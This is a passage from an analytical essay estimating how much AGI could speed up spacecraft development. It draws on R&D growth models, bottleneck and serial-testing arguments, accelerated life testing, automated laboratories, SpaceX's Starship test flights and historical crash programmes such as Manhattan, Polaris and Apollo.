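Jones then assumes that a laboratory spends a fixed budget in the best possible way. His equation (8) gives the resulting pace:

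**growth rate of Z = ζ × Z^(φ−1) × D ÷ [γ(μ/M)^b + (1−γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)**

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of an engine, and D is their budget. A machine costs μ and has productivity M, so a unit of machine work costs μ/M. A human worker earns a wage w and has productivity H, so a unit of human work costs w/H. The constant ζ sets the general pace of progress, and φ sets how much harder or easier progress becomes as Z rises.

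The limit on AI's contribution follows in three steps:

1. When people do everything, γ is 0 and everything under the division sign reduces to w/H.
2. When AI becomes unboundedly good at its share of the tasks, μ/M falls to zero and the machine term disappears. This leaves (1−γ)^(1/b) × w/H.
3. Dividing the new pace by the old one cancels everything else, and research speeds up by **(1−γ)^((1−θ)/θ)**.

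If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks and θ is −1, the exponent is −2 and research becomes up to 100 times faster. As θ becomes more negative, the exponent approaches −1 and the limit falls towards 10. Both limits assume perfect AI. With θ at −1, AI that is 100 times as cost-effective as people at its tasks makes research 28 times faster, and AI that is 10,000 times as cost-effective makes it 84 times faster. All these figures describe the initial pace, which falls later if ideas get harder to find.

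The result agrees with the rest of Jones's paper. For infinitely productive machines, he derives a speed-up with the same exponent, but using the machines' share of research spending instead of their share of tasks. The two shares are equal when machines are only just worth using, and research then runs at the all-human pace. Jones also gives a limit of 225 for automating 90 per cent of the tasks that people do today. This is higher than 100 because he starts from current research, where he assumes that machines already account for a third of spending. Automating 90 per cent of the other two-thirds leaves a fifteenth, and 15 squared is 225.

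AI is also only one kind of research machine. Much of the research spending that doesn't go on wages pays for telescopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings, which better software can't replace. In Jones's model, if AI becomes infinitely good at half of what machines do now and the human tasks don't change, progress speeds up only 1.44-fold. AGI would speed it up far more because it would also take over the thinking that humans do now.

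The best evidence on θ comes from a 2019 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that θ was negative in all of them, with a median of about −1. Their data compare people, so applying the figure to AI is an extrapolation. Jones supports the extrapolation with an example from economics, his own field. A computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced at anything close to that rate. He names rocket design as a field where θ is probably low, since one mistake can ruin the whole vehicle.

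### Money can move but time cannot

Jones's hundredfold limit depends heavily on moving money to the tasks AI does not do. Once AI does 90 per cent of the tasks for almost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining 10 per cent, ten times as much as before. If the money stays where it was, the exponent is 1/θ instead of (1−θ)/θ, and the limit falls from 100 to 10 when θ is −1, and from 10 to 1 (no speed-up) when θ is very negative.

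| Share of tasks AI does | Limit if θ = −1 and no money moves | Limit if θ = −1 and money moves | Limit if θ is very negative and money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

The 2.5 in the first row is the same limit as for the 20-year engine project, where thinking made up 60 per cent of the schedule. The two match because the formula for thinking and waiting is Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computers, and Jones points out that this law is the case where θ is −1.

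Extra money helps when the slow work consists of many separate experiments. A laboratory with ten times the budget can test ten materials at once, but it can't finish a one-year endurance test in five weeks. In Jones's equation, the pace rises in direct proportion to the budget without limit, and there is no term for experiments that must be done one after another. For a single machine late in its development, the column that assumes no money moves is the better guide.

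In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, who heads the economics team at Epoch AI, finds the same gap in standard growth models. He imagines engineers trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. He concludes that at any moment there is a ceiling on how much research effort a project can use.

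Tools that let engineers test many changes at once, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, can raise the ceiling. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. If it improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts of explosive progress still hold. If it improves more slowly, the explosion comes later, or growth rises to a higher rate without accelerating indefinitely. He believes a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little from history about where the ceiling is, and hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

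### Equipment and serial experiments in the growth equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider both problems in the footnotes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One footnote splits research effort, S, into cognitive labour, C, and physical inputs, P, which cover manual work and equipment:

**S = C^0.7 × P^0.3**

The 0.7 comes from US data in which labour accounts for about 70 per cent of research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow, a tenfold rise in the pace of progress needs about an 80-fold increase in cognitive labour, 3.7 times the 21.5-fold increase needed otherwise. Keeping up that pace for a decade raises the requirement further. The original 620-fold increase becomes 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800-fold, which is close to the 10,000-fold increase that MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for. The more exact figure of 1,100-fold becomes about 22,000-fold.

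Their conservative case has a 10 million-fold increase, so their forecast still holds by a wide margin. If equipment stays fixed for the whole decade, the equation gives about 170 years of progress in that case instead of 280.

The form of the equation matters more than the 30 per cent. Multiplying C and P together, which means θ is 0 in Jones's terms, implies that enough AI could make up for any shortage of equipment, so even a laboratory with a single test stand could reach any pace. If θ were −1, with the same 70 and 30 per cent weights and the same fixed equipment, research effort could never exceed 3.3 times its starting level, nor progress about 2.5 times its normal pace. Building more equipment would raise both limits, but the speed of construction would then limit progress.

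Another footnote, which credits Trammell with the idea, deals with experiments in series. A growing population of AI researchers would first take on the work that is easiest to divide. Eventually there would be almost nothing useful for extra researchers to do except wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this with a logarithm:

**growth rate of A = k × ln(S)**

The units of S are chosen so that a small increase in effort helps as much today as in the original equation, where 1 per cent more effort gives 0.75 per cent more progress. This sets ln(S) at 1.33 today. Multiplying effort by 10 million adds 16.1, which raises ln(S) to about 17.5, or 13 times its current value, so the pace of progress also rises only about 13 times. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount, about 1.7 times today's pace.

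A thirteenfold pace is still more than tenfold, but research reaches it only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, the pace climbs steadily from 1 to 13 and averages about 7, so the decade yields roughly 70 years of progress. The logarithmic equation also omits fishing out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear" in this version, especially when fishing out is added back.

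The choice between these equations affects the forecast far more than any plausible change in the number of AI workers. The evidence does not show which one is right, because no field has received a 10 million-fold increase in research effort. For spacecraft hardware, the logarithmic version seems more accurate than the original. It may still be too generous, because it puts no limit on how much additional researchers can speed up progress, whereas a serial floor would.

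### Why an average says little about one technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because slow fields can't lower the average by much. But a starship can't launch until the last technology it needs is ready, and the average can be a very poor guide to how long that takes. Suppose the ship needs four technologies, each of which would take human researchers 40 years, and AGI speeds up their development by factors of 50, 20, 10 and 2. They would be ready after about 10 months, 2 years, 4 years and 20 years. The average speed-up is about 20, which implies a wait of two years, but the ship couldn't launch for 20. If the fastest of the four sped up another hundredfold, the average would rise above 1,200 and the launch date would stay the same.

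A forecast of a century of progress in a decade is an average, so individual technologies could arrive earlier or later than it suggests. A technology that consists almost entirely of software could arrive much earlier. The forecast is therefore weak evidence both for and against a near-light-speed craft within two years of AGI.

The argument is open to doubt even for the whole economy. Jones describes a double bottleneck in which slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy because people need what all the fields produce. Overall growth would then depend more on the slow fields than on the fast ones. Denain and Ho add in their Epoch AI essay that real GDP growth could even fall during what anyone would recognise as an economic explosion.

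### Better experiments and simulations

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make much better use of each experiment. If equipment is scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Companies would have strong reasons to buy more equipment. At first, people could run the experiments under the direction of AI scientists, and robots could take over later.

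This is a good argument, because bad designs waste a great deal of time. In the engine plan above, builds and tests would take at least 102 months for a human team whose first three full-size engines failed, but 48 months if AGI got the engine right the first time. That more than halves the time without making any single test faster. However, even a perfect design has to go through the chain once.

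Simulation could remove some links. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could often replace physical experiments in materials science, robotics and biochemistry, and they note that AI could reanalyze existing data. If engineers trusted their simulations enough to skip the material samples and the small engine, they would remove 18 months of work from the longest chain. But the floor would fall by only 12 months, from 48 to 36, because the full-size engine would then have to wait for the test stand.

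Skipping those steps is also risky. If the simulation were wrong and the first full-size engine failed, the floor would rise to 54 months, which is longer than if the small tests had been done first. The risk is lowest where engineers have plenty of measurements to check the simulation against, as they do for ordinary rocket engines. It is much higher for dust impacts at a tenth of the speed of light.

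MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI researchers could also master many fields at once or spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem. These abilities would help most with discoveries that people have missed for lack of insight. They would shorten a test programme only if they led to a different design or a better test.

### How much research depends on equipment

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a broader case against research-led explosions in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that most of a researcher's work is not abstract reasoning, and that such reasoning is worth much less without equipment and data.

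They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from a US survey of occupations, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6, including just one of the five most important. Many of the other tasks involve handling samples or operating instruments such as electron microscopes. They then had an AI model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results. Some of the tasks judged to need more than abstract reasoning, such as planning studies, require judgement and sustained attention but not physical work. AGI could do those, so the list exaggerates how much work would remain for people and robots.

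Erdil and Barnett also estimate that research spending accounts for only about 20 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment. Spending follows a similar pattern, with about $5 trillion a year going to capital investment and $1 trillion to private research.

Erdil and Barnett's most precise argument concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1 and one input stays fixed, output cannot rise past a limit, however much of the other input is available. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated it at 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett conclude that if AI research were similar, the gains from AI improving only its own software would level off before efficiency had risen tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good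 estimate for AI research.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives the most detailed reply. It converts the elasticity of 0.7 into a bottleneck parameter of about −0.4, which plays the same role as Jones's θ. With that value, if researchers and computing matter equally and computing stays fixed, AI software could progress at most 6 times as fast as now. Other economic estimates put the maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

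Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks that the parameter most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would put the maximum above 30. Its reasons apply to spacecraft to very different degrees:

- **The estimates cover a narrow range.** Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two. AGI would change it by many factors of ten. This is equally true of hardware, and it weakens optimistic and pessimistic extrapolations alike.
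- **Bottlenecks weaken in the long run.** Firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise software research within days or weeks. A spacecraft builder would also have to construct new factories and test sites.
- **AI workers would be smarter and faster, not just more numerous.** The economic estimates don't measure this. It should help engineers too, mainly by reducing the number of failed designs.
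- **Experiments on AI get cheaper as AI improves.** When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A more efficient rocket engine doesn't let a test stand run two firings at once.

Forethought observes that a washing-machine factory would gain less than an AI laboratory from optimising every part of its work, and that it has no clear equivalent of the laboratory's small-scale experiments. Engineers do test small models of large machines, so a rocket company has some of that advantage, but it is still more like the factory than the laboratory. Even for AI, Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large software explosion within a year without more hardware.

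Erdil and Barnett also argue that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory machines have already automated large parts of research without an explosion of progress. A reader commenting on the forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* objected that automated coding had become very good only recently and that few organisations had adapted to it. That objection looks stronger now that METR estimates a doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement. But a doubling is still small given how much coding AI now does, so the historical argument keeps some force.

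The post calls science a "strong-link problem", in which the best ideas matter most and the number of bad ones hardly matters. This fairly describes the search for a new propulsion principle, where one success can make up for a thousand failures. Building a starship is the opposite, because one bad valve can destroy the whole craft. More intelligence may therefore help most at the start of a technology's development and less as engineers approach a finished machine.

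Bottlenecks also matter less if AI keeps taking over more of the slow tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research sectors that feed into one another, and an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces runaway growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, so those tasks limit the speed of progress. Neither result is an estimate of when a starship would be ready. Even if robots take over every task in a flight test, the flight will still take as long as the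 flight plan requires.

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI could greatly accelerate technology, but they expect this to happen mostly through AI doing ordinary work across the economy, including building the infrastructure that experiments need. For spacecraft, that would mean AI helps more by building test stands, making parts and running factories than by adding scientists.

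## Ways to shorten building and testing

Engineers can lower the serial floor by changing how they build and test. They already use all the methods below, and AGI could apply them on a much larger scale. Each method works only under certain conditions. If a team ignores those conditions, a finished machine may break and the team may lose the time it saved.

### Many prototypes at once

A team can save time by building several designs at once. Suppose a full-size engine takes 18 months to build and fire, as in the engine plan above, and each design has a 30 per cent chance of working. Trying one design at a time takes 3.3 attempts on average, or five years. If the team builds five different designs at once, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, so it needs 1.2 rounds on average, or less than two years. This saves more than three years but requires about six engines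 on average instead of 3.3.

These figures hold only if the designs fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose all five rest on the same belief about how hot the chamber wall gets, and that belief has an even chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all five fail. If it is right, each has a 60 per cent chance of working. Any single design still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five works falls to just under 50 per cent, and fifty more prototypes based on the same belief would hardly raise it. Different prototypes breaking in the same way is a warning sign of this problem. Copies of one AI model may be prone to it because they are likely to share mistaken beliefs.

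### Simulation in place of tests

A good computer model lets engineers reject bad designs without building them. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. The 787 still entered service more than three years late. Much of the delay came from suppliers who delivered parts late or unfinished, which simulating the wing could not have prevented. In 2009, engineers bent the wings of a full-size airframe and found damage where the wings join the body, which Boeing's computer model had not predicted. This delayed the first flight by almost six months.

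Engineers check a model in two ways. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, which AGI could do without building any test hardware. Validation means comparing the model's predictions with measurements, which someone has to make. A model can match every known result and still be wrong at a higher temperature or speed, where an effect that was too small to notice becomes important. The best check is to write down a predicted range before each new test. If the result falls outside that range, the model isn't ready to replace the next test.

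Simulation has replaced full-scale tests where engineers already had plenty of data. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, after more than a thousand of them, and now assesses its ageing stockpile using supercomputers and smaller experiments. Its weapons laboratories have mostly kept to designs close to ones they had tested, and they can check their models against the old results, whereas engineers have no comparable test data for a fusion rocket.

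A failure of Starship, the reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, is a recent example of the risk. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX schedules 10th test flight for Starship, details recent setbacks* (2025) describes the loss of a diffuser, a part that controls how gas enters the fuel tank. SpaceX's analysis before the flight predicted no failure, but the part broke and the company lost the vehicle. Engineers then broke a diffuser in the same way on the ground by recreating the flight conditions, so a ground test could have caught the fault earlier if anyone had known which conditions to use. According to The Spokesman-Review, the redesigned part ran under flight-like stress for more than ten times its expected service life without damage.

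### Accelerated life tests

Spacecraft builders rarely have time to test a part for as long as it has to last. In a review of accelerated tests, Escobar and Meeker (2007) describe a communications satellite whose schedule leaves eight months to test parts that must last 10 to 15 years in service. The test therefore has to age the parts 15 to 22 times faster than normal.

Heat is the most common way to do this, because many kinds of damage are chemical reactions or movements of atoms, which go faster when a part is hot. The Arrhenius equation describes how much faster. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* defines the acceleration factor as a part's life in normal use divided by its life in the test. For temperature, this is:

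**acceleration factor = e^[(Eₐ ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]**

- **Eₐ** is the activation energy, the energy barrier that atoms have to get over for the damage to happen. Engineers measure it in electronvolts (eV).
- **k** is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 eV per kelvin.
- **T_use** and **T_test** are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins.

Take an electronic part that normally runs at 55 °C, has an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and goes into an oven at 125 °C:

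1. The temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvins, so 1/T_use − 1/T_test is 0.000536.
2. Eₐ ÷ k is 0.7 ÷ 0.00008617, or about 8,120.
3. Multiplying the two gives 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 78.

The part ages 78 times as fast in the oven, so ten years of wear take about 47 days.

ReliaWiki warns that if engineers assume an activation energy instead of measuring it, that assumption alone determines the result. The table below shows how large the error can be for the same two temperatures.

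| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Normal use represented by 47 test days | Test time for ten years of wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 5.4 years | 88 days |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 10 years | 47 days |
| 1.2 eV | 1,740 | 224 years | 2 days |

Most parts can fail in more than one way. Suppose the part above also has a slow fault with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, which would destroy it after three years of normal use. In the oven, this fault would take about 170 days to appear. But the test ends after 47 days, so the part passes with a predicted life of at least ten years and then fails in service after three. The test would have to run for 19 months at 125 °C to cover ten years of both kinds of damage.

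Engineers could also make the opposite mistake and spend months fixing a fault that would never have happened during the mission. For example, a fault with an activation energy of 1.2 eV that would take 200 years to appear at 55 °C shows up in the oven after 42 days.

A guide from the standards body ASTM calls it crucial that the same failure mechanism limits a product's life in the test and in use. To check this, engineers run the test at several temperatures and plot the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/T. The plot is a straight line if a single mechanism is at work, and it bends where another takes over. But they will miss a bend that lies below the lowest temperature tested. They can also cut open the failed parts to see what broke, and keep a few parts running under normal conditions for comparison. Heat doesn't make every part wear out faster. Cold is the harsher condition for plasma-filled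 bulbs, according to ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference*.

For a probe with a 50-year design life, the same oven test would take about eight months if the activation energy is 0.7 eV, but almost eight years if it is 0.3 eV. Raising the temperature shortens the test only until something melts or a new kind of damage begins. AGI could help a great deal by working out which damage mechanisms matter and designing a separate test for each, so the tests could run side by side.

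Engineers can also speed up a test by using a part more often. A valve that opens once a day for 50 years opens about 18,000 times, and a test rig that opens it every minute reaches that number in 13 days. But this leaves out the idle time in which seals harden and lubricants dry out. The main antenna of NASA's Galileo probe failed to open fully in 1991, probably because it had lost lubricant during years of storage and several truck trips.

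Meeker and Escobar (1998) warn in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that using tests under harsh conditions to predict life under normal ones raises serious concerns. In a later paper, Meeker and others add more pitfalls, including very large extrapolations and accelerated tests of whole systems. A spacecraft contains many materials that age at different rates, and a temperature suitable for testing its chips might ruin its batteries. Accelerated life tests therefore work best on separate parts, so they can miss faults that appear only when the parts run together.

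### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots prepare and measure samples, and software uses the results to choose the next ones. In July 2025, a group led by Milad Abolhasani at North Carolina State University reported one of the clearest measured gains from this approach. Its laboratory makes quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals, by pumping chemicals through thin channels. Earlier systems mixed one recipe, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measured the product. The new one changes the recipe continuously and takes a measurement every half second. It collected at least ten times as much data as the earlier method in the same time, and used less material.

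Ten times as much data yields less than ten times the progress, because researchers learn little from some of the extra measurements. A whole project speeds up by even less. In the engine plan above, testing samples of material takes 6 of the 48 months, so doing it ten times faster would shorten the plan by 11 per cent, to 42.6 months.

Automation also does not remove all the waiting between rounds of experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which makes proteins without living cells. The laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40 per cent. The experiments ran in six rounds because the model needed each round's results to plan the next.

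An automated laboratory can also repeat one mistake in every sample. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. In many cases, its software had apparently mistaken a known, disordered material for a new, ordered one. AGI should be better at reading X-ray data than that software was, but an independent check would still be worthwhile before anyone builds an engine from a new alloy.

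These laboratories suit work on small samples, such as alloys, superconductors and shielding. They help much less with tests that need a large machine or a long wait.

### Starship's test flights

SpaceX has been developing Starship by flying it often and accepting the loss of some vehicles. The rocket has a lower stage, the booster, and an upper stage, the ship. Both are meant to land between the arms of the launch tower and fly again. SpaceX made short flights with the ship alone from 2019 to 2021 and has launched the complete rocket 15 times since.

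| Flight | Date | Days since last flight | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | | Engines failed, the rocket spun out of control, and the launch badly damaged the pad |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | 212 | The stages separated for the first time, but SpaceX lost both |
| 3 | 14 March 2024 | 117 | The ship reached its planned speed but rolled out of control and broke up on re-entry |
| 4 | 6 June 2024 | 84 | Both stages came down at sea under control |
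| 5 | 13 October 2024 | 129 | The tower caught a booster for the first time |
| 6 | 19 November 2024 | 37 | The ship restarted an engine in space; damage to the tower forced the booster to land at sea |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | 58 | Leaks and fire destroyed the first Version 2 ship |
| 8 | 6 March 2025 | 49 | An engine failure destroyed the ship |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | 82 | A booster flew for the second time; SpaceX lost both stages |
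| 10 | 26 August 2025 | 91 | The ship released dummy satellites and came down under control |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | 48 | The ship repeated that success on the last Version 2 flight |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | 221 | The first Version 3 ship came down as planned, but booster engines failed to restart |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | 63 | The ship released working satellites; the booster hit the sea hard |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | 66 | The ship reached orbit for the first time |
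| 15 | 13 November 2026 | 46 | The tower caught a ship for the first time; the booster came down at sea |

The series took 1,303 days, an average of 93 days between flights. The intervals didn't shrink steadily; the shortest was in 2024. Two gaps of about seven months make up a third of the total. During the first, SpaceX repaired the pad and added a water system to protect it. The second came before the first flight of Version 3, which had a new engine and used a new pad. A ground test had also severely damaged the booster SpaceX originally planned to use, and SpaceX scrapped it.

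#### What the failures taught

Several flights met conditions that ground tests had not reproduced. On Flight 7, the ship vibrated several times more strongly than it had in testing, according to *Explosion of Starship Flight 7 traced to fires in rocket's 'attic'*. The vibration strained the fuel system until it leaked and caught fire. Flight 8 ended at a similar point, but SpaceX traced the loss to a hardware failure in one of the ship's engines. Space Connect reports that the company ran more than 100 long engine firings on the ground to understand the failure.

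SpaceX lost the ship on Flight 9 after the diffuser failed. The company brought the booster down at a steeper angle as an experiment, and the forces on it were higher than predicted. They most likely broke a fuel pipe, and an explosion followed. The experiment still gave SpaceX a limit to design for, and the company chose a gentler angle for the remaining boosters of that version.

Version 3 of Starship brought new faults. Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX targets July 16 for Starship Flight 13, reveals what went wrong*, reports that a change in how the ship started its engines left the Flight 12 booster pointing 90 degrees away from its intended direction. Some of the booster's engines also failed to restart. SpaceX adjusted the engines' alarms and automatic shutdowns to suit the conditions it had measured in flight with many engines running together. On Flight 13, all 33 engines fired for the manoeuvre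 that had gone wrong before, but Payload's *starship sticks the water landing on flight 13* reports that only 5 of the 13 landing engines then worked.

By Flight 14, SpaceX was confident enough to test the booster's limits. According to the company's account, reproduced in David's *SpaceX Report* (2026), SpaceX deliberately had the booster use up the remaining liquid oxygen in its main tank on the way back. One of the ship's engines shut down early, so controllers brought the ship down sooner than planned. On Flight 15, the ship stayed up for about 22 hours before the tower caught it. The booster was supposed to return to the tower too, but EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026) reports that it ran low on fuel and that SpaceX was still looking for the root cause.

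#### Redesigns that had to wait

A rocket has to get through its launch before anyone can test its heat shield on re-entry. SpaceX lost three ships in a row on Flights 7 to 9, so it could not use those flights to test experimental heat-shield tiles, including an actively cooled one, or the fittings by which the tower would later catch the ship. Nine months passed between the controlled re-entries of Flights 6 and 10. An early failure therefore destroys a vehicle and also delays tests of every later part of the flight until the next attempt.

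Some improvements also had to wait for new hardware. After Flight 9, SpaceX planned larger steering fins so that boosters could again descend at steeper angles, but *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* says the fins would not be on Flight 10. Further improvements to prevent a repeat of Flight 8's engine failure went into the next engine, Raptor 3, which first flew on Flight 12, more than 14 months after Flight 8.

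Building many vehicles in advance helps after an accident. When a ship exploded on a test stand in June 2025, SpaceX used the next one and lost about two months. The drawback is that vehicles already in the factory have the old design, and engineers have to decide whether to rebuild them or fly them with known weaknesses.

Regulation caused some of the delay, though less than the number of investigations suggests. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) lists investigations after Flights 1 to 4, 7 to 9 and 12. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the Flight 12 investigation 52 days after the flight, and the next launch came 11 days later. SpaceX was also repairing the faults during that time, so the investigation may not have been the longest step. Flight 8 launched before the FAA closed its investigation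 of Flight 7. Regulators can also approve some losses in advance. The Space Review reports that the loss of Flight 9's booster needed no investigation because SpaceX already had an exception for damage caused by that kind of test.

#### How much time this method saves

SpaceX's own forecasts were far too optimistic. In November 2024, Kathy Lueders, who managed the launch site, said the company hoped to catch a ship within six months and to launch up to 25 times in 2025. It launched five times that year and caught its first ship two years after she spoke. In mid-2024, NASA officials expected one Starship to transfer fuel to another in orbit during the first half of 2025. SpaceX now plans to demonstrate this in early 2027.

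Catching a ship is also only one step towards rapid reuse. *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13* (Lapointe, 2026) quotes Dan Rasky, a former NASA heat-shield engineer, calling the current heat shield "a dead-end" for missions that need full and rapid reuse. The successful catch in November doesn't show whether he is right, because SpaceX has yet to fly a ship twice.

The dates give a rough estimate of how much time AGI could save. If every interval had been as short as the shortest, 37 days, the 15 flights would have taken 17 months instead of 43, a compression of 2.5. If better designs had also cut the number of flights to eight, the flights would have taken less than nine months, a compression of about 5. Better factories and more launch pads could also shorten the 37-day interval. But SpaceX achieved that interval with an older version of the rocket, one that had already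 flown successfully, so 37 days may be too short for a flight that follows a major redesign.

Frequent test flights work for Starship because each lasts between an hour and a day and gives engineers a great deal of data. They are less useful when equipment must run for years before engineers can tell whether it works. A team could launch twenty probes in the first year, but if all twenty had the same fault and it appeared after five years, the extra probes would have saved no time.

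### What crash programmes achieved

Governments have sometimes given a project top priority and almost as much money as it could use. The table below compares three famous successes with two large American programmes that went slowly or failed.

| Programme | Start | Result | Scale | What engineers already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (atomic bomb) | August 1942 | First explosion in July 1945, after 2 years 11 months | About 130,000 people at the peak; $2 billion | The discovery of fission and rough estimates of how much material a bomb needed |
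| Polaris (submarine missile) | December 1956 | First patrol in November 1960, after 3 years 11 months | About 250 main contractors and 9,000 subcontractors | Nuclear submarines, ballistic missiles and solid rocket fuel |
| Apollo (Moon landing) | May 1961 | Landing in July 1969, after 8 years 2 months | About 400,000 people at the peak; $25 billion | Rockets that reached orbit, and a large engine already in development |
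| Nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946 | Cancelled in 1961, after 15 years | About $1 billion | Nuclear reactors and jet engines |
| Space Launch System (Moon rocket) | October 2010 | First flight in November 2022, after 12 years | About $24 billion by the end of 2022 | Engines and boosters from the Space Shuttle |

The costs are in the money of the time, so they do not compare directly.

#### The Manhattan Project

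In 1942, nobody knew which method would produce enough material for an atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project built plants for three ways of enriching uranium and, at the same time, reactors to make plutonium. It also worked on two bomb designs. The gun design fired one piece of material into another, and the implosion design used explosives to squeeze a ball of material.

The project needed this backup in 1944. In April, the physicist Emilio Segrè and his group tested the first plutonium samples from a reactor and found that they gave off too many neutrons for the gun design. The chain reaction would start before the pieces had come together. The physicists couldn't make this measurement until a reactor had produced the samples, so extra staff could not have brought it forward. In July, the Los Alamos laboratory gave up on the plutonium gun and moved most of its effort to implosion, which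 a small group had been studying since 1943. The first implosion bomb exploded a year later. If the project had pursued only the gun design for plutonium, it would have had to start work on implosion from nothing.

#### Polaris

The US Navy saved time on the Polaris missile partly by accepting a range of 1,200 nautical miles in the first version, instead of the 1,500 it had wanted, so that submarines could carry it by 1960. It also got its first missile submarine sooner by cutting in two an attack submarine that was already under construction and inserting a section for the missiles.

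The Navy also took a large risk. When the programme began, no warhead was light enough for the missile, but the Navy designed the missile around the physicist Edward Teller's prediction that one would be ready in time. He was right, but if he had been wrong, the Navy would have had a finished missile and submarine without a warhead to fit them.

The Polaris programme also produced PERT, a method for finding the critical path, or longest chain of tasks, in a large project. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who studied Polaris, concluded that PERT did more to persuade outsiders that the Navy was well organised than to speed up the work. Finding the critical path can shorten a project only if managers are able to change the tasks on it.

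#### Apollo and testing all the stages together

NASA first planned to test its Saturn V Moon rocket one stage at a time. The first flights would have carried a working first stage and dummy upper stages, which later flights would have replaced with working ones. In November 1963, George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered engineers to fly all the working stages together from the start. He reasoned that if the first stage worked, the same flight should be ready to test the next one, since engineers would learn nothing about that stage by flying a dummy.

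The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, and all three stages worked. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two second-stage engines and failed to restart its third stage. Engineers found the causes with the help of ground tests, and the third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December, after only two flights without a crew.

Testing all the stages in one flight depended on years of ground testing. The Saturn V's first-stage engine tended to burn unstably and destroy itself, and engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests to fix the problem. NASA also fired each complete stage on a test stand before launch. Soviet engineers also flew all the stages of their N1 Moon rocket together, but they never fired its complete 30-engine first stage on the ground. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed while that stage was burning. A combined test saves flights only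 when the stages are nearly ready, because a fault in the first stage prevents any test of the rest.

AGI could speed up staffing for a programme like Apollo more easily than construction. Apollo took about four years to reach its largest workforce, while a company could start thousands of AI engineers as soon as it had the computers. NASA also needed about three years to build its Mississippi test site for the Saturn V's stages and carry out the first firing there. Construction robots might shorten that, if enough of them existed when the programme began.

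#### Are these programmes typical?

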